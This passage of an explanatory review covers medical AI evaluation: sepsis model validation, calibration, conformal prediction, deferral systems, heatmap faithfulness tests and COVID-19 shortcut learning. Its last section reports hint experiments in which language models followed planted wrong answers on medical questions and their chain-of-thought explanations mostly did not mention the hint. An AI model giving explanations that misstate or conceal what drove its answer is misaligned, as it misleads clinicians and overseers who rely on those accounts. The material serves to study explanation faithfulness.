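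The Epic sepsis model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

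Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the alarm was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the old version's share. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within 12 hours.

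This history supports London's argument in one respect. The first version was a readable model, a form of logistic regression. The second adds together many small decision trees and is much harder to follow, but it was more accurate at every site, though retraining on local records may account for part of the gain. Neither London nor Ghassemi and colleagues would have approved the first version on Epic's figures alone.

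It also shows how rarely hospitals meet London's conditions. Each version was in use for about three years before a large independent test appeared. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

The comparison with drugs also fails here, because an aspirin tablet is the same in Michigan as in Georgia, but a model may need different settings in each place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second sepsis model needed an alarm threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. Using Emory's threshold in Michigan would have missed many more patients. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases didn't have one in time.

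Even within one hospital group, a model's measured accuracy depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. On the same patients, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

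Drug trials usually measure whether patients do better, so evidence of accuracy is weaker than the evidence that justifies a drug. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. Researchers can run trials of patient outcomes on AI, as they did with breast screening in Sweden, but a hospital will seldom find one for the tool it is buying.

### What defenders of explanation reply

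Some philosophers reply to London that accuracy helps patients only if doctors interpret the output well and patients accept the treatment. A less accurate system might therefore do more good if its users understood it. The GPT-4 experiment supports the claim that accuracy isn't enough, since GPT-4 scored 92% on its own but barely helped the doctors who had it. The experiment gives less support to choosing a system that users can understand, because GPT-4 can already give reasons in plain English when asked.

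Another reply is that validation measures accuracy across a group, not for one patient. If a quarter of flagged patients have sepsis, a clinician can't tell from that figure whether her patient is one of them. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests contrastive explanations, which name the most influential inputs and the values that would have changed the result. An alert might show that it would not have fired at a normal heart rate. A nurse who knew that the patient had just climbed the stairs could then discount the alert. Contrastive explanations are less open to the objection about heatmaps, but only if they are faithful to the model.

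Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI surpasses doctors, doctors would have a professional duty, other things being equal, to follow systems whose workings nobody can meaningfully understand. They see a difficulty in this, because doctors would still have to make decisions together with their patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that keeping a doctor in charge moves responsibility from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe.

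The two sides disagree much less about what developers and auditors need. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, and *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* describes researchers using them to check whether a model's reasoning fits medical knowledge. Such a check caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. It might also have caught the sepsis model's use of antibiotics if outsiders had examined the model's inputs before hospitals started using it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* recommends that developers compare heatmaps with experts' markings and test whether the heatmaps stay stable when the image changes slightly. It says interpretability should support prospective validation, not replace it, and recommends that developers report explanations together with the system's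 uncertainty or an option to give no answer.

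## The case for showing uncertainty and handing doubtful cases to clinicians

A hospital that knows its AI is right 90% of the time still doesn't know which tenth of the results are wrong. Some researchers think clinicians most need to know when to doubt an answer, and can manage without knowing why the system gave it. Kompa, Snoek and Beam argue in *Second opinion needed* (2021) that medical AI should be able to return "I don't know" when it is very uncertain about a patient, so that the clinician can order another test or consult a colleague. Beam also co-wrote the critique of heatmaps with Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner that year.

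Doctors routinely ask for second opinions on unusual cases, but Kompa and colleagues found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. A radiologist complained in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

### Measuring a model's uncertainty

The simplest measure is the probability that the model already produces. It is useful only if it is calibrated. To check this, developers sort the model's outputs into groups with similar confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

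expected calibration error = Σ (outputs in group / all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 200 outputs:

| Average confidence | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 points |
| 55% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 points |

The error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 points. The overall confidence of 77% and the overall accuracy of 74% differ by only 3 points, because the model's underconfidence in one group partly offsets its overconfidence in another.

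Neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer models, attributes this to the usual way of training them and describes recalibrating them afterwards as standard practice. For example, if predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, a developer could relabel them as 80%. This corrects the numbers but doesn't make the model any better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gave every patient a 7% risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify which patients were more likely to develop it.

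A probability can also be unstable, meaning that slightly different training data would have produced a different one. Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of a simple heart-disease model, each on a random resample of the same patient records. They estimated one patient's risk at 55% and another's at 65%, with standard deviations across the versions of 7.6 and 15.3 points. They would therefore want more information about the second patient before acting.

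An **ensemble** applies this idea to neural networks. A developer trains several networks on the same data, averages their predictions and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. If five networks put a child's risk of pneumonia at 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, the average is 60%. The average is also 60% if they give 20%, 40%, 55%, 90% and 95%, but their disagreement gives a clinician good reason to review the case. Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation because it uses a single network, running it many times with different parts switched off at random.

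An AI's assessments may well be unstable in the same cases where it misleads clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet. When wrong AI advice led examiners to change their decisions for the worse, the AI's assessments were often unstable. The examiners did not see any measure of the AI's uncertainty, so the study can't show whether a warning would have helped them.

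### Conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** replaces the single answer with a list of diagnoses that includes the true one at a rate the user chooses. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) used it on skin lesions. For a rate of 80%, with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Collect past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. Suppose there are nine.
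2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means the model did badly on that case.
3. Sort the results: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.
4. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the chosen rate, and round up. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off is the eighth result, 0.70.
5. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose result would be 0.70 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

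Suppose a model lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If it gives a child a 50% probability of pneumonia, 35% of a collapsed lung, 12% of fluid around the lung and 3% of nothing wrong, it lists pneumonia and collapsed lung. If the probability of pneumonia is 92%, it lists only pneumonia. If no diagnosis reaches 30%, the list is empty, which means the model is too uncertain to suggest a diagnosis.

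The method works because the new child, if she comes from the same population as the nine earlier patients, is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so her true diagnosis will fall within the cut-off eight times in ten. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. But a poor model produces long lists, and so does asking for more certainty. At 90%, the cut-off rises to 0.90 and the first child's list grows to three diagnoses. At 95%, the calculation requires a tenth result when there are only nine, so the list has to include every diagnosis.

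The guarantee holds on average across patients, but it need not hold for a particular patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a list of diseases B and D at 95% as meaning that the disease is B or D with 95% probability, which is true only as an average. If the lists include the true diagnosis for only 45% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 95% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 90%. Kompa and colleagues compare this to quoting a cancer patient the average survival rate for the disease instead of an estimate based on her own condition, and they note that no method can, in general, give a guarantee that holds for each patient.

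The guarantee also holds only on average across all the sets of past cases a hospital might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that, because the guarantee formally holds for a set of any size, inexperienced clinicians may rely on sets that are too small. With a target of 80%, the rate a hospital actually gets has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points with nine cases and a little over 1 point with 999.

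It is also unclear how clinicians would use such lists. A list may make it clearer that several diagnoses fit the evidence than a single diagnosis with a percentage would. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds no clear account of how lists affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

With **deferral**, the system gives no advice on a doubtful case and leaves it to a clinician. The simplest rule is a threshold. If a mistake costs 1 and a deferral costs c, answering costs 1 − confidence on average, provided the confidence is calibrated. The system should therefore defer when

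confidence < 1 − c.

If a deferral costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the threshold is 80%.

Suppose an AI misreads 200 of 1,000 X-rays, and 120 of those mistakes are among the 240 X-rays where its confidence is below a set threshold. If clinicians read those 240 unaided and get three-quarters of them right, they make 60 mistakes. Deferral leaves the AI's other 80 mistakes in place, so if nobody corrects them, the total falls from 200 to 140. Deferral may even make those 80 harder to catch, since clinicians who know that the AI withholds doubtful answers have a reason to check its other answers less carefully.

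A fixed threshold also doesn't account for whether the clinician would do any better on the deferred case. Researchers at Google and DeepMind built CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) to take this into account. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described the system in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and learns from the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the correct answer, such as a biopsy result, for each past case. It estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each possible score, and defers when it is the clinician. A setting adjusts the balance between catching disease and avoiding false alarms.

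When there are few cancers to learn from, many different thresholds fit the past cases equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made no difference on large datasets, but it worked better than a plain search for the best thresholds when fewer than about 1,000 cases were available.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, with an updated version of a breast-cancer model Google had already published. In Britain two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The headline result was that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than that system and reduced clinicians' work by 66%, without detecting fewer cancers. In the preprint's detailed figures, the fall in false positives was closer to a fifth. The team also tested a different breast-cancer model at NYU Langone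 Health in New York, and five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Each cell in the table below gives the share of diseased people caught, then the share of healthy people cleared.

| Setting | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, England | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| Breast screening, New York | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
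| Tuberculosis, Bangladesh (one of five products) | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |

The English detection rates look low because the team counted every cancer found within 39 months of the scan. The New York rates are based on only about 30 cancers.

CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five tuberculosis products, but it gave no benefit for the two most accurate ones. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the deferral rule directly to the test cases and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on using those two products without deferral. Deferral helps only if clinicians do better than the AI on cases in some identifiable range of scores, and for the best products there was hardly any such range.

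All these results are retrospective. The researchers combined AI scores with decisions clinicians had already made, and no clinician received a case because CoDoC had deferred it. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. A radiologist who sees only the cases a machine found difficult might read them more carefully, tire sooner, or call back more women because she expects more disease. Researchers in Sweden have tested a related use of AI scores during actual breast screening, using them to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

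### What radiologists did with probabilities

A hospital could show clinicians the AI's probabilities and let them judge, instead of taking doubtful cases away from the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients from Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave the probability of each disease, without a heatmap or any reasons. The radiologists read cases with and without these probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. They also gave their own probabilities, so the researchers could measure how much the AI changed their assessments. The reference answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

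CheXpert matched the reference better than 78% of the participating radiologists did. Seeing its probabilities brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to CheXpert's but did not make them more accurate on average, because the probabilities improved accuracy when CheXpert was confident that disease was absent and reduced it when they were in the uncertain middle range. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4.0%.

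To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the two opinions. The best-fitting version, leaving out random variation, was

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × log-odds from own reading + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence,

where the AI's evidence is how many times likelier its result is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. Suppose a radiologist puts the risk at 20%, and the AI's result is nine times likelier if the disease is present. If the two opinions were independent, giving both full weight would raise the risk to 69%. With the weights from the experiment, she would arrive at about 34%. On average, then, radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

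Giving the AI too little weight would, on its own, only have shrunk the benefit, so the harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's probability as an independent opinion, even though they and the AI look at the same X-ray and part of what the AI detects is already in their own estimates. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a reader who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

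Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually split cases between radiologists and AI instead of having them share each one. The AI would decide the cases it is sure about, and radiologists would read the uncertain ones without seeing its output. In their calculations for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, radiologists would handle about half of the cases, most of them without AI, if a missed diagnosis was considered harmful enough. Radiologists also took 4% longer when they had the AI's help.

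Kompa and colleagues suggest that a system that abstains could still display its output with a warning. The radiologist experiment supports deferral but counts against displaying the output, because the uncertain probabilities were the ones that did harm. Hiding them may be safer.

The case for splitting work between AI and clinicians is less secure when the AI's probability of disease is high. Few patients had a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about letting AI confirm disease by itself. The radiologists were also new to this tool, although they had studied 50 examples of its output, and those who use it for months may learn to combine its opinion with their own more effectively. The calculations suggest that training would be worth trying, because a reader who combined the two correctly would beat both the AI and most radiologists. No group saw the AI's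 diagnosis without its probability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of AI advice as a whole.

### Does showing uncertainty help people catch mistakes?

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that earlier research suggests confidence scores can help people rely on AI appropriately if the scores are well calibrated. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues say that limited research has compared good and bad calibration. Clinicians have taken part in some experiments with confidence cues, including ones on chest X-rays and tissue slides.

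*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a small test in which five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses in which it was wrong. Some of the model's wrong answers came with low uncertainty, so the scores would have encouraged the experts to accept them. The test shows that a score doesn't prevent overreliance, but it can't show whether a score reduces it, because nobody judged the cells without the scores.

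A larger study has been presented to doctors in a misleading way. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) offers physicians design and training advice based on an experiment with 272 participants. It recommends showing how accurate the AI has been on similar past cases, and says this is especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), which shares most of its authors with the later article, appears to describe the same experiment. The participants were American adults, not physicians, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. They guessed whether people in Californian census data earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and it was right on 80% of the 40 people in the main task. To estimate its accuracy on similar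 people, the researchers trained another decision tree to predict its mistakes, then reported how often the AI had been right within each of that tree's groups.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Advice, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

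Only the groups shown an ordinary confidence score or the AI's accuracy on similar people did significantly better than people without AI. Showing accuracy on similar people worked no better than showing the confidence score. Both groups also scored slightly higher than the AI did by itself, which is mildly encouraging for both displays.

The results for wrong advice matter more. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that both displays correctly warned participants about four of them and falsely reassured them about the other four. The warnings cut the odds that participants followed the wrong advice by about 40% to 45%, compared with advice alone. When the reassurance was false, the confidence score multiplied those odds by 2.8 and accuracy on similar people by 1.9, though the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. Showing accuracy on similar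 people therefore made participants more likely to go wrong than advice alone did on the AI's confident mistakes, which is where Gurney and colleagues see a special benefit.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Confidence scores, ensembles, conformal lists and deferral rules all estimate uncertainty from past cases. The main objection is that a model can be confidently wrong about a patient unlike those cases, or about one whose image contains a misleading cue the model has learned to rely on.

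Kompa and colleagues expect a good uncertainty estimate to help with unfamiliar patients. For example, a model that locates organs on scans should show high uncertainty for someone whose organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. They cite a benchmark in which ensembles gave good estimates on unfamiliar data, but some other methods worked well only on simple datasets. They acknowledge that the conformal guarantee does not generally hold when the patient population changes. A cut-off based on adults' X-rays, for instance, has no such guarantee for children.

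CoDoC worked after one such change, but only once it had been trained on local cases. Its developers took the breast-cancer model from the English test to an American screening centre whose patients were not in the model's training data, and the model's accuracy fell. They then trained CoDoC on 8,783 cases from the centre, including 139 cancers. CoDoC caught 56.9% of cancers, compared with 50.0% for the centre's radiologists, and correctly cleared 87.5% of healthy women, compared with 88.0%. This training required knowing which of those patients had cancer, and a new hospital may have to wait months or years to find that out for its own patients.

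Shortcuts are harder to deal with because the patient may look familiar to the model. Suppose surgeons at one hospital usually draw on the skin only around moles they suspect, so that 95% of the marked moles are melanomas. A model that relies on the ink gives a marked mole a 95% probability of cancer even if it is harmless, and at that hospital the score is well calibrated. The networks in an ensemble have probably all learned the same association, so they agree, and the conformal list contains only melanoma. At a clinic where nurses mark every mole before photographing it, the model would be just as confident and usually wrong. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk had a similar flaw.

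With enough biopsy results from the second clinic, a system like CoDoC could learn to defer even when the AI's score is high, because it compares scores with outcomes. It could not learn this at the first hospital, because the score is its only information about each case. It would treat the harmless marked mole like the melanomas that score 95%, and the AI is nearly always right at that score there. A dermatologist could tell the mole from the melanomas if she knew that the ink had produced its score, but to know that, she would need an explanation that reliably shows what the model used.

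## Whether heatmaps and written rationales show what the model used

An explanation is **faithful** if it matches the model's calculation, and plausible if it looks right to a clinician. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can reveal a fault inside the model only by chance, and it may hide one. Researchers have devised several tests of faithfulness, most of them for heatmaps.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

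Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the most familiar heatmap method in *Grad-CAM* (2016). *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, an August 2026 article on chest X-rays, reports that Grad-CAM and its predecessor are still widely used because they are simple and practical.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers that respond to patterns. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps. Each is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. To explain a pneumonia score y, Grad-CAM takes these steps:

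1. For each cell of each feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how much y would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients across each map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), where Aₖ(i, j) is the value in one cell of map k and Z is the number of cells.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero: heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).
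4. Stretch the result to the size of the image and colour it.

Here is an invented example with two maps of four cells each. Map 1 responds to haze and map 2 to clear lung.

| Cell | Map 1 | Its gradient | Map 2 | Its gradient | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
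| Bottom right | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2. In the top right cell, for instance, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The finished heatmap is brightest at the top left and blank along the bottom.

The clinician therefore can't see that the clear lung at the bottom right lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture, and keeping them made the heatmaps worse at locating objects. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but a diagnosis also depends on evidence against a disease. Averaging also loses information. If a map's gradients were 0.8, −0.8, 0 and 0, its weight would be zero and it would add nothing to the heatmap, even though the score depended on it. The heatmap is also coarse. A typical grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on an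 X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels across.

### Scrambling the model

If a heatmap depends on what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

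Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did a plain map of the gradients for each pixel. Guided Backprop traces the score back to individual pixels, discarding negative values, and its maps barely changed when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually becomes the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers were randomized, although the pixels counted for and against the prediction no longer matched those in the original map. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging heatmaps by eye.

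Whether a method passes also depends on the test images. In a photograph of a single bird, any method that picks out edges will highlight the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. Passing is still weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it.

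### Tests on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections of X-rays, one with 10,675 images labelled for collapsed lung and one with 14,863 labelled for pneumonia. The team retrained InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, standard image networks of the 2010s, for each disease.

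They first measured how well each heatmap matched the area that experts had marked as diseased. The score, which has a maximum of 1, rises as the map covers more of the marked area and falls as it highlights more outside it. They compared the heatmaps with the output of networks trained specifically to locate the disease, and with an average of all the experts' markings, which was the same for every patient.

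| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its maps from whole regions instead of single pixels, beat the average marking, a map drawn without looking at the patient's X-ray. The other seven methods, including Grad-CAM, did no better than that average.

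Arun and colleagues also repeated the randomisation test. A method passed if fully randomising the network changed its maps more than switching to a different X-ray did. Five of the eight methods failed on collapsed lung and two on pneumonia. XRAI, which had located disease best, failed on both, so it was among the methods least sensitive to what the model had learned. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop passed on both, although Guided Backprop had failed under Adebayo's criteria.

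The researchers also trained the same network twice and compared the maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, agreement for collapsed lung ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, compared with 0.98 for networks trained to locate the disease. Some disagreement is legitimate, because two equally good models may use different evidence. But when a hospital installs a retrained version of its software, the highlighted areas could move even if the diagnoses stay the same.

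*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists, using sets of 30 networks trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test X-rays to provide the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods. According to the study's preprint, its overlap with the reference was 26.6% worse than the second group's on average, and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. This comparison covered only X-rays on which the model had correctly found the abnormality.

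The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% worse than the radiologists'. Its overlap was better than theirs for consolidation and partly collapsed lung tissue, perhaps because these findings are hard to outline. The model detected support devices such as tubes very accurately, with an AUC of 0.97, but the heatmap's brightest point landed on the device in only 36% of cases. Heatmaps tended to be more accurate when the model was more confident, though the correlation was weak (0.29).

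A heatmap can match an expert's outline poorly and still be faithful to the model. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and a model may use the tube as a shortcut. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the tube and score badly, while an unfaithful one that happened to cover the collapsed lung would score well. Saporta and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the models or the heatmaps were at fault. They most fear that someone will reject a sound model because of a bad heatmap.

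A more direct test keeps only the parts of the image that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how much of the prediction remains. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) did this with chest X-rays. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for randomly chosen regions, while a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. The study advises caution with this measure because its ranking of the heatmap methods disagreed with how focused the maps looked. Adebayo's results make that a weak reason to doubt the measure. A better reason is that an X-ray with most of its area missing is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the model's output may be erratic.

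Newer work tends to build the explanation into the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an interpretable version of the vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. Its maps did change substantially when the model's weights were randomized, though the images weren't medical. *MedicalPatchNet* applies the idea to chest X-rays with a model that works patch by patch, and compares its maps with Grad-CAM's on Saporta's outlines. If such a model's prediction is a combination of scores for separate patches, a map of those scores is faithful by construction. A poor match with the outlines would then count against the model, so the ambiguity in Saporta's results would not arise.

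### How heatmaps exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Imperfect heatmaps can still be useful to someone who has time to check them. In 2020 researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data made the task too easy. The positive X-rays often came from one source and the negative ones from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to tell them apart.

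They trained models in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays collected mainly from figures in scientific papers and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The models did well on new X-rays from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Heatmaps suggested a reason, since they sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, the corners of the image and the shoulders. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team eventually audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays.

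DeGrave and colleagues then tested what the heatmaps had suggested. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive X-ray and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones, raised the odds about 700-fold. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. The network altered the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also added and removed side markers.

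The heatmap method was a refinement of integrated gradients, which had done badly in Arun's tests. That mattered less here because the researchers used the heatmaps only to form hypotheses, which they could test by editing the images. A clinician with one X-ray and one heatmap can't run such tests, and she may not recognise a side marker as suspicious until she has seen it highlighted on dozens of films.

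The study also weakens the case for relying on validated accuracy. The researchers showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body, in X-rays from new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model could use it as a shortcut and still pass a test on outside data.

Heatmaps are poorly suited to revealing some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks trained to respond to a single image property and found that positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. Three collections that medical professionals had assembled showed no such difference. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image, so a heatmap has no specific area to highlight.

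### Whether written rationales match the process

Many language models write out a **chain of thought**, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this text is faithful only if the answer depends on the stated steps and the text leaves out no important influence. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, though they accept that a model can report bad reasoning faithfully.

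Barez and colleagues cite a simple case in which an explanation from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, did not match its calculation. Researchers traced the model's internal calculations as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate with something like a memorised table. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one. Barez and colleagues suspect that such mismatches are common because these networks run many calculations in parallel, while a written explanation has to present them as one sequence.

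Researchers usually test whether a written explanation is complete by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In one 2025 experiment, explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and those from DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Some researchers caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and newer models may behave differently. Medical researchers often assume that chain of thought shows the model's actual reasoning. Of 35 medical papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, 14 based their methods or safety claims on that assumption.

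In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a hint test on three models, since replaced by newer versions, using 100 medical exam questions. They added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy | 65 points | 69 points | 74 points |
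| Explanation mentioned the hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

A clinician may well type in the diagnosis she suspects, though she wouldn't normally tell software that a wrong answer is correct. These results suggest that a model could repeat her suspicion and support it with a medical argument that never mentions that she suggested it. The question's layout, however, had little influence. The models did not start choosing option B when it was the correct answer to every worked example.

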